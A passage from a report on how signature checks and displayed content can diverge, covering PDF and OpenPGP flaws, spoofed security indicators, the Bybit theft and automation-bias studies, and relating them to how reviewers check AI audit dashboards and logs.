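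Only the macOS versions of PDF Editor 6 Pro and PDFelement Pro withstood every attack. Both treated the certification as invalid after any annotation, even if the document's author had permitted annotations, and neither could report a valid certification once someone had added a signature. As with the shadow attacks, the safest programs rejected changes that the format was designed to allow.

Adobe, Foxit and LibreOffice provided patches in late 2020 and early 2021. Rohlmann and colleagues called the existing countermeasures "only a patchwork" and helped work on the next PDF specification. They also reported that they often struggled to tell from a program's messages and symbols whether an attack had succeeded, even though they knew how PDFs work and what the program should have displayed.

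### The OpenPGP.js flaw of May 2025

OpenPGP.js is a software library that web-based email tools use to encrypt messages and check signatures. An email tool passes it a message and gets back the text and a verification result. *CVE-2025-47934*, by Codean Labs, the security firm that found the flaw, explains how the result could fail to match the text. The library looked for the text once to check the signature and again to return it. In certain malformed messages, the second search found a different text, so the library returned "valid" with words that nobody had signed.

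The forger needed only one genuine signature from the victim and the text it covered. *CVE-2025-47934 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists versions from 5.0.1 until the fixes in 5.11.3 and 6.1.1 as affected. Detached signatures, which are stored separately from the text, were safe because the library returns no text when it checks one.

An email tool could have misled its user even if it displayed the text and result exactly as the library returned them. This could have happened to a careful developer, because it was common practice to take both from a single call, as the official example code did.

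Codean Labs reported the flaw on 6 May 2025, and the maintainers released fixes on 19 May. Mailvelope, an encryption tool for webmail, released an update the same day. Proton Mail also uses the library, but the flaw did not affect it. The maintainers have since begun making the library reject malformed messages before it checks them.

### The GnuPG findings of December 2025

People also run GnuPG directly by typing commands into a terminal, a text-only window. In December 2025, Lexi Groves and Liam Wachter presented 14 findings about OpenPGP tools and similar software at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. *Responses to gpg.fail* (Brockmeier, 2026) reported that 11 of them affected GnuPG. Some were ordinary programming errors, but several involved differences between what GnuPG had verified and what the user saw.

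One flaw in GnuPG let a forger swap the text it displayed when a user verified a detached signature and then viewed it with the decryption command, according to Privacy Guides' *Multiple Vulnerabilities Found in GnuPG* (2026). heise online's *39C3* describes another flaw, which let a message include control codes that wrote almost anything in the user's terminal, including false instructions that appeared to come from GnuPG. Müller and colleagues had reported a related flaw in 2019, in which a file name inside a message could overwrite any part of the terminal.

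The cleartext signature format keeps the signed text readable between marker lines and puts the signature underneath. GnuPG's *Cleartext Signatures Considered Harmful* (2025) dates the format to the first versions of PGP in the early 1990s. The format encourages people to read the file itself, but the words they see there may differ from those the program verified.

Werner Koch, who created GnuPG and still maintains it, disputed how serious the findings were, calling a memory-corruption flaw "the only serious bug from their list". Jacob Bachmeyer, a participant on a security mailing list, thought most of them were edge cases and that one would fool only inexperienced users. Groves replied that software should do its best to guard against human error, and admitted that this one would have fooled her. After she explained another finding in more detail, Bachmeyer agreed that he had missed something.

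Koch fixed the detached-signature bug in early November, before the talk. Koch (2025) added in *T7903*, a message named after the bug's tracking number, that users should always know which type of signature to expect. Koch refused to remove cleartext signatures because too many systems depend on them. Koch sees no problem with the format if people have GnuPG write out the signed text and read that copy.

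Sequoia PGP's *Thoughts on To Sign or Not to Sign* (2026) blames misuse more directly. It attributes the attack on Sequoia, another OpenPGP program, largely to a user who had translated GnuPG's commands word for word and then ignored Sequoia's output. The developers also acknowledged a bug. When the researchers asked Sequoia to check a cleartext signature, it checked a signature of another type in the same file.

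Whether these cases count as divergences depends on what a competent reader can be expected to know. If Sequoia's output identified the text it had verified, someone who ignored that output is solely responsible for the mistake. Koch expects more of GnuPG's users, who have to know in advance what kind of signature a file should contain and distrust the readable text in front of them. But Brockmeier points out that GnuPG's recommendation against cleartext signatures had been only a short phrase in its manual. Someone could read everything on the screen carefully and still form a false belief about what was signed, which is a divergence even if an expert would have avoided it.

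GnuPG 2.5.14, released in November 2025, fixed the memory-corruption flaw. Version 2.4.9, for the older series, followed on 30 December without an announcement. As of 21 January 2026, GnuPG still supported cleartext signatures, and Sequoia's developers planned to fix their own bug by the end of March.

### One component verifies and another displays

These failures all occur because one component checks a signature over certain bytes, another generates what appears on the screen, and nothing forces them to use the same bytes.

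In email, the two components are often separate programs. Fifteen of the 20 OpenPGP clients that Müller and colleagues tested relied on GnuPG, which reports its results in about 100 kinds of text line. An OpenPGP message can contain parts nested inside other parts, but GnuPG's report does not show the nesting, so the client has to infer which part GnuPG verified. The cryptographer Peter Gutmann doubted that most people could do this even with the OpenPGP standard open in front of them.

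Even when one program both checks the signature and displays the content, it can use different data for each job. A PDF viewer may check the signature over the original bytes and then draw the page from the latest additions. OpenPGP.js handled both jobs in a single call and still used two different texts. Neal Walfield, one of Sequoia's developers, said that whatever happens after the check should use the verified data, never the original file. All of them broke this rule. W3C's standard for XML signatures gives much the same advice, to "see" what is signed.

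Airmail's plugin and the four PDF viewers that failed to detect missing information got the verification result itself wrong, so displaying the verified bytes would not have prevented these failures.

Software can also display a signed message wrongly when the signature check is sound, because it needs more than the signed bytes to display the message. In 2014 Daniel Kahn Gillmor showed that changing an unsigned header, which told the email client how to turn bytes into letters, could make a signed price appear as £13 a week when the signer had typed a different character before the 13. The client displayed exactly the bytes it had checked, and the signature remained valid.

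## Imitated interfaces and security indicators

Interface spoofing occurs when an indicator or a whole screen comes from something other than the software whose result it appears to show. In most of the email and PDF failures, the genuine program ran its check and then displayed the wrong thing, so the vendor could fix the fault by changing that program. A spoofed tick can appear without any check having been run. The genuine program may have no bugs, and patching it would not help because the reader never sees its output.

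The two problems can overlap. The email clients that drew their "valid signature" mark inside the message area had a design fault that made spoofing easy.

### The trusted path

The US Department of Defense dealt with spoofing in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually called the Orange Book, which graded computer systems by how well they protected secrets. At the time, many people shared one computer through terminals, and a program left running on a terminal could display a false login prompt and collect the next person's password.

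The Orange Book required systems graded B2 or above to have a trusted path, a channel between a person and trusted software that other software can neither imitate nor alter. At B2, the path had to cover logging in, and only the user could open it. At the stricter B3 grade, it also had to be "unmistakably distinguishable from other paths".

On Windows, ordinary programs cannot intercept Ctrl+Alt+Delete, so the login screen that appears after a user presses those keys comes from Windows. A user who skips this step and types a password into whatever is already on the screen gets no protection.

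A web browser draws the frame of its window, including the address bar, but the website can draw anything inside that frame, even a picture of a padlock or another browser window. The frame shows only the page's address and whether the connection is encrypted. On an audit dashboard, the "verified" tick is in the part of the window that the website draws. A reviewer can tell from the frame that the page came from the auditor's address, but not that the tick came from the program that checked the log.

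### Copied padlocks and false browser windows

In *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) asked 22 university students and staff to tell genuine websites from fraudulent copies. The participants knew that some sites were false, so they were probably more alert than people at home. They judged 19 sites, of which seven were genuine, nine were copies that criminals had used, and three were copies that the researchers had built. The average participant got 11.6 right, slightly fewer than the 12 that someone would have got right by rejecting every site.

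One false site, a copy of PayPal, displayed a fake address bar and fake security indicators, and 18 of the 22 participants accepted it as genuine. Twenty accepted an exact copy of a bank's homepage whose address had two v's in place of a w. One of those 20 was a customer of the bank, had expert knowledge of security, and used every indicator the browser offered.

Five participants looked only at the content of the page and got the five lowest scores. Others noticed the browser's padlock but gave more weight to padlocks inside the page, where any designer can put one. Good design also persuaded participants, and its absence made them doubt genuine sites. Seventeen of the 22 rejected a genuine login page that had no graphics and used another company's address.

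Nine years later, browsers had new indicators and the public had heard much more about phishing. In *Why phishing still works*, Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson (2015) found that people told to look for phishing sites detected 53% of them. The detection rates that Dhamija and colleagues list for their 12 false sites also average 53%. The two studies used different sites, so the exact match is a coincidence, but there is no sign of much improvement.

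### Missing indicators at a bank

It may be harder to notice a missing indicator than to spot a bad copy. In *The Emperor’s New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) tested this on 67 customers of one bank. Each customer had chosen a picture that the bank promised to show at every login, and the bank had told them not to enter a password without it. The participants logged in several times to look up details such as the date of the last transaction. In the last three logins, the researchers introduced increasingly obvious signs of danger.

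| What participants saw | Entered password, all participants | Entered password, own account only |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption indicators in the browser | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| A maintenance notice in place of the picture | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| A full-page warning against continuing | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The totals shrink because the researchers left out people whose responses they could not confirm. The warning stopped far more people than the missing indicators did, but it always came last, so some participants may already have been suspicious by the time they saw it.

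Only 28 of the 67 participants used their own accounts. The other 39 played a doctor and used a test account, and 20 of those read an extra paragraph about the doctor's concern for password security. The paragraph did not help. Among those playing the doctor, 12 of 17 who had read it entered the password despite the warning, compared with 10 of 18 who had not.

Schechter and colleagues concluded that role-playing makes people less careful, which would cast doubt on many other security studies, but their evidence is thin. Participants who used their own accounts differed significantly from the two role-playing groups combined (p = 0.037), but not from the role players who had read nothing about security (p = 0.184). The researchers made four such comparisons, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. It is still plausible that people take more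 care with their own money.

Andrew Patrick argued in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* (2007) that even the people using their own accounts were not behaving naturally, because they had agreed to do online banking for researchers in a Harvard classroom and would have failed the task if they refused to log in. Patrick also thought the study had lost its most cautious recruits. Three had refused to sign the consent form, and five had said they could not remember their login details, perhaps as an excuse.

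A reviewer of the study replied under Patrick's commentary that people forget passwords all the time. The missing recruits matter less than Patrick implied. Even if all eight had taken part and stopped when the picture disappeared, 23 of 33 own-account users would still have entered their passwords. Patrick's point about obedience is harder to answer, because it applies to almost any experiment in which people know researchers have set them a task.

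### Company names in the address bar

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest study, whose participants did not know they were being studied. It examined the company names that browsers once displayed beside some web addresses. To have its name shown, a company bought an Extended Validation certificate, for which the seller checks that the company legally exists. The name was supposed to help people notice a false site, which could not get a certificate in the real company's name.

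For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid these names from 1% of the people using its standard version and compared them with another 1% who still saw the names. Each group contained millions of installations. If people relied on the names, those who no longer saw them should have left sites sooner or entered less information, but they did neither. People submitted forms at a rate of 43.49% without the names and 43.45% with them, and the differences in downloads and in the use of saved card details were no larger than chance would explain. Among the 20 most visited sites with such certificates, only one had a statistically significant drop in visits after correction for the number of tests.

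Thompson and colleagues, who all worked at Google, acknowledge that some people might have used a throwaway password when the name was missing, which the experiment could not detect. They also note that the sites were genuine and had their usual addresses. A missing name might have prompted someone to take a second look at a false site with an odd address.

They also ran surveys. One showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or HSBC, and some versions gave the wrong country beside the company's name. At most 8% of any group mentioned that the country looked strange. Another showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page at an address belonging to TinyURL, a service that shortens web links, and 85% identified the site as Google. Across the surveys, none of the 14 ways of displaying names and addresses significantly changed how comfortable people felt about logging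 in.

Even a correct name could mislead. One researcher obtained a genuine certificate for "Stripe, Inc.", a company with the same name as the well-known payments firm but incorporated in a different US state.

### Why browsers removed the names and the padlock

In August 2019 Google announced that Chrome would move the company names from Extended Validation certificates into a panel that opens when someone clicks the padlock. O'Brien (2019) wrote in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* that the names did not protect users as intended, took up space and could be confusing. Apple had already removed them from Safari in 2018.

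Callan (2019), in *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them*, objected that the certificates were a highly effective way to establish who runs a site. Callan worked for Sectigo, which sells them. The objection gives some support to improving the design, because the Chrome experiment tested only the existing one. But a certificate can establish a company's identity without changing what people do when they see its name.

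The browser padlock meant that the connection was encrypted, but nearly all phishing sites had encrypted connections too. In Google's 2021 research, only 11% of participants understood precisely what the padlock meant, according to a Google post quoted by Search Engine Journal. Google had already decided by 2018 that people should expect the web to be safe and see a warning when it is not (Chromium Blog, *Evolving Chrome's security indicators*, 2018). It announced that it would replace the padlock in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), and Chrome switched to a neutral icon of settings sliders later that year.

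Trask and colleagues, who ran the double-blind test of Google's Gemini model, hope attested AI tests will get an icon like the browser padlock. Most people misread the padlock even though it was usually accurate. An attestation icon would show which program ran a test, but many readers might think it means the model is safe.

Thompson and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt people rather than small signs of approval. The bank study partly supports this, since the full-page warning stopped nearly half of the participants. When Dhamija and colleagues tested a less forceful warning about a doubtful certificate, 15 of the 22 participants accepted the certificate without reading the message.

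### The Bybit theft of February 2025

The participants in these studies were ordinary web users, many of them students, and they had little at stake. An audit reviewer is paid to examine evidence and might look more carefully. However, the theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, involved professionals with a great deal to lose.

On 21 February 2025 Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives approved what appeared to be a routine transfer between two of the company's accounts. Half an hour later the chief financial officer phoned Zhou to say that all the ether, a cryptocurrency, was gone. The three had unknowingly given control of an account to hackers, who took about $1.5 billion. The FBI said the North Korean government backed the hackers, according to a New York Times report reprinted as the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025).

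The account used Safe{Wallet}, made by the company Safe, and released money only after three people had signed. A signer read the details of a transfer on Safe's web page, then approved it on a hardware wallet, a small device that stores the signing key and has its own screen and buttons. Ordinary software on a computer cannot draw on that screen, so the device comes much closer to a trusted path than a web page does.

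Attackers had altered Safe's page. According to Zhou's account, as BlockSec reports it, the page displayed the transfer the executives intended while a different transaction went to their devices for signing. The altered page came from Safe's own systems, so the browser would have displayed the right address and an encrypted connection, and a user who applied every lesson of the phishing studies would have found nothing wrong.

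It is less certain what the devices displayed. Some hardware wallets list the details of a request, while others display only a hash. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, compared the intended and false requests as they would appear in MetaMask, a browser wallet that can connect to a hardware wallet. The two looked slightly different, but the part that mattered was not human-readable. One setting differed from those in Bybit's usual ether transfers, but Bybit had used the same setting for a legitimate transfer in January. An executive who read the details of the false request could easily have approved it anyway.

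Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put more responsibility on the signers. He said in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published by Communications of the ACM, that they had approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device. Rivas and colleagues agree that the signers trusted the page and did not check carefully, but they regard this as a predictable result of asking people to approve unreadable data. Their explanation is more useful for designing a review process, because the device was independent of the page but gave the signers nothing they could readily compare with what the page showed.

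Bybit said within hours that the attack had "masked the signing interface", according to The Block's *How the largest crypto exchange hack happened* (2025). Safe replied that it had found no evidence of a compromised page and considered a compromise highly unlikely. Many security researchers agreed with Safe at first and suspected that the signers' own computers had been compromised.

Investigators from the security firm Sygnia then traced the attack to Safe's systems and found no sign that Bybit's had been compromised. Safe confirmed their findings, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. On 26 February Bybit said the attacker had been able to "totally deceive signers". Safe's chief product officer, Rahul Rumalla, said his team had since created new security features.

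Zhou accepted part of the blame. "I should have paid more attention on this area," he told the New York Times, adding that Bybit should have moved away from Safe. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* reports that Bybit had known Safe's software was incompatible with another of Bybit's security services. heise online's *Biggest theft in history* reports that Charles Guillemet, an executive at the wallet maker Ledger, called such an incident in 2025 "completely unacceptable". Ledger sells a competing storage system and, according to BlockSec, made the devices on which the executives signed.

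### Three approvals and one display

Requiring three signatures protects a company against one dishonest executive or one stolen key, but much less against a false display that all three signers read. The attackers only had to alter one page. Under the researchers' first theory, as The Block pointed out, they would have had to infect every signer's device.

A simple calculation shows how little extra approvers can add. Suppose a display is false, and each approver has a chance *c* of discovering this from some other source. If their chances are independent, the probability that all *n* of them approve is:

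(1 − *c*)^*n*

| Chance that each approver notices | One approver | Three approvers | Ten approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

A single approver who notices nine in ten false displays gives better protection than three who each notice half. The formula also overstates the protection that large groups give, because approvers who see the same unreadable data on the same kind of device tend to miss the same things.

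Separate computers do not solve the problem by themselves. In October 2024 hackers took $50 million from Radiant Capital, another cryptocurrency business, after compromising its developers' laptops. The Block reports that the laptops displayed what looked like the usual Safe page while the developers signed something else.

In *The Bybit Incident*, Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu (2025) call for companies to validate each transaction through several independent channels. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) also blames the Bybit loss partly on too little independent verification before approval. European payment rules already address a related risk by requiring the code that authorises a payment to be specific to its amount and payee, and to become invalid if either changes (*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, 2026). This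 stops someone from reusing an approval for a different payment, but the payer still needs a truthful display of what the code will authorise.

One theft is not enough to estimate how often a group of approvers is misled by a shared display, since attempts that a careful signer stopped seldom make the news. The reasoning also applies to AI audits. If three members of a company's safety board approve a chatbot after reading the same dashboard, their three votes rest on one piece of evidence. Bybit's executives could not take back a transaction once it had gone through, but the signed log of an audit is still there after the board votes, and any member can ask for someone to check it with different software.

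## Automation bias and how well people check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without adequate checking, even against contrary evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem that the automated aid did not flag, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid when it is wrong. Suppose a reviewer has the signed log of 1,000 test prompts open beside a dashboard that flags nothing. The reviewer makes an omission error by never looking for the four harmful answers in the log, or a commission error by finding one and approving the chatbot anyway because the dashboard recommends it.

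The Bybit theft showed that professionals can approve a transaction that is displayed falsely, but not how often people notice a false display. Experiments give a better idea of how often they do, although the relevant ones come from aviation, medicine, programming and elections, not from AI audits.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, which used a flight simulator to compare people flying with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had it did worse than those who relied on the instruments alone.

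In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made omission and commission errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This suggests a limit to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may stop a reviewer from following bad advice, but the reviewer still has to work out where to look when the display flags nothing.

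### Complacency, reasonable reliance and algorithm aversion

Complacency is a failure to keep watching. People with several jobs to do tend to neglect the one a reliable machine is handling. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both depend on how people direct their attention. They also say that experts are prone to both and that simple practice does not cure complacency.

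People can make mistakes with an automated aid without being biased. A tool that is right 99 times in 100 will occasionally mislead a sensible user who had no practical way to check it. Alberdi (2009) objected to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause for errors that have several. Managers who assume a single cause tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address the other causes. Before calling an error automation bias, one should ask whether the user could have found contrary evidence, and whether an adequate check would have included it.

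People can also trust automation too little. This tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement is called algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

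### Checking figures from company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and the workers had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and put errors in some. Half of the workers had to correct any figure they rejected, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect.

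The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites this experiment as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI's errors when correcting them takes effort. But the extra work made the workers less willing to object to any figure, right or wrong, so they also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68% with the extra work and 66% without.

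Workers with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptical workers did, but the type of error made a larger difference. Workers caught 82% of mistakes such as two confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to recognise. Comparing a dashboard's total with a log is the easier kind of check, while deciding whether a chatbot's answer deserved the grade "harmless" is closer to the harder kind.

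Every worker saw the AI's figures, so the experiment cannot show how many of the mistakes the AI caused. Some workers would have misread the tables even without the AI's figures.

### Pathologists and West Point cadets

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates in front of them. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

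In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer that agreed with the AI. In another 29, an expert corrected a wrong answer by following the AI's advice. Despite the new errors, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had the AI.

Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more common. There were 19 among the 280 judgements made against a ten-second countdown and 19 among the 280 made without one. But the switched estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 without it. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

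The 7% figure could overstate automation bias. Nobody repeated the task without AI, and estimates of this kind vary a good deal, so some experts might have crossed the threshold on a second attempt anyway. The figure could also understate the bias, because the 560 judgements include many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

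In the easier trials with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0% of the time. These rates are shares of all such trials, including those in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and skill in the practice rounds, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

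The cadets' training in AI and military decision-making may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were mostly men, they scored 77% in practice compared with the public's 52%, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public. The public sample came from nine countries.

The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public made almost no distinction. Giving weight to such a label makes sense if the label is accurate, but in the experiment it was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so trusting it didn't help the cadets.

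Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. Their totals match the number of all easy trials with an AI adviser, so the totals seem to include trials where participants kept a first answer that was already right.

### Programmers and passing checks

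The experiment most similar to showing people a green tick on a dashboard involved programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. Before handing in each task, participants had to run automatic checks and get a passing result. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

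The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task and code that visibly failed the checks for another. For the third, it wrote code with a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a stated requirement. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance.

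Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 cases and where their efforts failed. Few participants relied on the checks alone.

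| How far participants got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Looked into a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop was between cases where people did some extra checking and cases where they checked something relevant. In 23 cases, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five cases, they had evidence of the defect on the screen but did not see what it meant, much as one would expect from Parasuraman and Manzey's emphasis on attention.

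Two participants had the same warning about the automatic checks. One said of the checks and some test cases, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The other noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the code treated capital and small letters alike, tried it, and found the defect.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many defects participants fixed. The time participants spent on a defect was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. They also spent a smaller share of their time typing when they fixed a defect, perhaps because they were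 reading and thinking.

Some of these misses were probably due to difficulty rather than automation bias. Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Nobody reviewed the same code without the passing checks, so the experiment does not show how many defects people would have missed anyway. Difficulty explains the confidence ratings less well. People who found the timetable task difficult had good reason to feel unsure, yet their average confidence was 4.08 out of 5.

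Like these passing checks, a tick beside "signature valid" is accurate about what the software tested, but even a reader who knows its limits may stop there. An audit reviewer may have an even harder job than the programmers, who could read the code and run it as often as they liked.

### What happened after a visible failure

Overall, a visible failure did not make people more careful with the next task, although Dissanayake and colleagues had expected it to. Participants fixed about four in ten silent defects whether these came before or after the visible failure in the same round.

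The timing seemed to matter, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust in the agent.

This is weak evidence for how quickly vigilance fades. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the result was close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.046). Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. The drop is also larger than fading vigilance would predict. If people had returned to their usual level of care, they should have fixed about 39% of the defects, as they did before a visible failure, but they fixed 9%. Either the correct task made them more trusting than they had been at the start, or chance made the drop look larger than it was.

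After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had actually performed, and a longer-lasting improvement followed. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. This time they chose more relevant things to check and were better at recognising a defect when they saw one. They did not check more often, and their confidence hardly changed.

Practice and suspicion of the researchers may each account for part of this improvement. One participant who had failed a task in the first round said the result suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". A reviewer at work has no reason to suspect planted errors in the dashboard unless the employer occasionally plants them and tells reviewers about the practice.

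### Voters and printed ballots

In some American elections, people vote on a ballot marking device, a touch-screen computer that prints a paper ballot. The paper is the official record, so voters are supposed to read it before putting it into a scanner. This is the closest well-studied case to comparing a display with the record behind it. The worry here is that the screen is right and the record is wrong, the reverse of this report's concern, but voters still have to notice that the two differ.

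Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), set up mock polling stations in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The 241 participants thought they were trying out a new kind of voting machine. The screen showed their choices correctly, but the machine altered one of the 13 contests on every printed ballot. Some participants were prompted to check the paper, and some voted from a list of candidates they carried.

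| Prompt | Participants | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| Spoken reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| After printing: the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing: have you reviewed each selection? | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| List of candidates, and told the paper is official | 13 | 100% | 38% |
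| List of candidates, and asked about reviewing | 21 | 95% | 86% |

Signs and early reminders had no measurable effect on reporting. Eleven of the 30 people in the group with the sign did not notice it. A prompt between printing and scanning worked better, but only the last combination raised reporting by a statistically significant amount. The groups were small, and Bernhard and colleagues warn that slight differences in wording may matter. The researchers also chose the candidates on the lists, and people voting for unfamiliar names may have checked them more carefully than they would have checked their own choices.

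When asked about reviewing the printout, one voter replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right." Twelve participants said they found the paper trail reassuring or would only be comfortable voting on paper, but only three of them noticed that their own paper ballot was wrong. A signed log could similarly reassure people even if nobody opens it.

Even people who notice a discrepancy may not be sure what caused it. Of the 44 people who mentioned one in the exit survey, five thought they might have made the mistake themselves. When an audit reviewer finds a wrong total, somebody else can still compare the log with the display. The screen that a voter saw is gone, so officials cannot tell whether the machine was faulty or the voter forgot what they had chosen.

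### Failing to look and failing to notice

Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, argued that a low detection rate combines two different failures. People may not look at the record, or they may look and miss the error. Their own mock election had 108 voters, of whom 25 examined the printout and 19 of those found a change:

share who looked × share of those who noticed = 25/108 × 19/25 = 19/108, or about 18%

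Only 18% of people overall found something, but 76% of those who looked did. Instructions raised the share who looked from 2% to 44%. Kortum and colleagues concluded that the main problem was getting people to try. *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, 2022) describes a later experiment that required everyone to check and reports only four errors across 1,440 contests.

The voters in Ann Arbor who looked at the printout did much worse than Kortum's. With no prompt, 40% looked at it but only 7% reported the error, or about one in six of those who looked. This is probably because Bernhard and colleagues counted any glance of at least two seconds as looking, and most of their voters had only their memory to compare with the paper. Kortum's voters held a written list of the candidates they were supposed to choose. Some of their ballots also had changes in 40% of the contests,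 which gave them more chances to find one.

So Kortum's optimism applies to people who have both versions in front of them and a reason to compare them line by line. A reviewer with only a dashboard is worse off than any of these voters, because the voters knew whom they had chosen and the reviewer may not know what the log contains until somebody opens it.

### Whether low stakes exaggerate the effect

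Participants in an experiment lose little if they get something wrong, so they may check less than they would at work. Some of the programmers said this was true of them. One said that "these tasks felt low stakes" and that they would have checked more if the outcome had mattered.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some support for this objection. Among studies of AI systems that give reasons for their output, it counts nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from an online marketplace for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three others with experts and realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. But experts also know more about the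 subject, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of stakes from that of knowledge.

Direct attempts to raise the stakes have had little effect. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus for accuracy, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only £0.75 and went to the top 10%, so it is a poor test of how people check when a career or a company's reputation is at risk. In a 1998 experiment, Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some professional pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect either. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots were also prone to "remember" signals that had never appeared, so a reviewer's sincere account of what they checked may be wrong.

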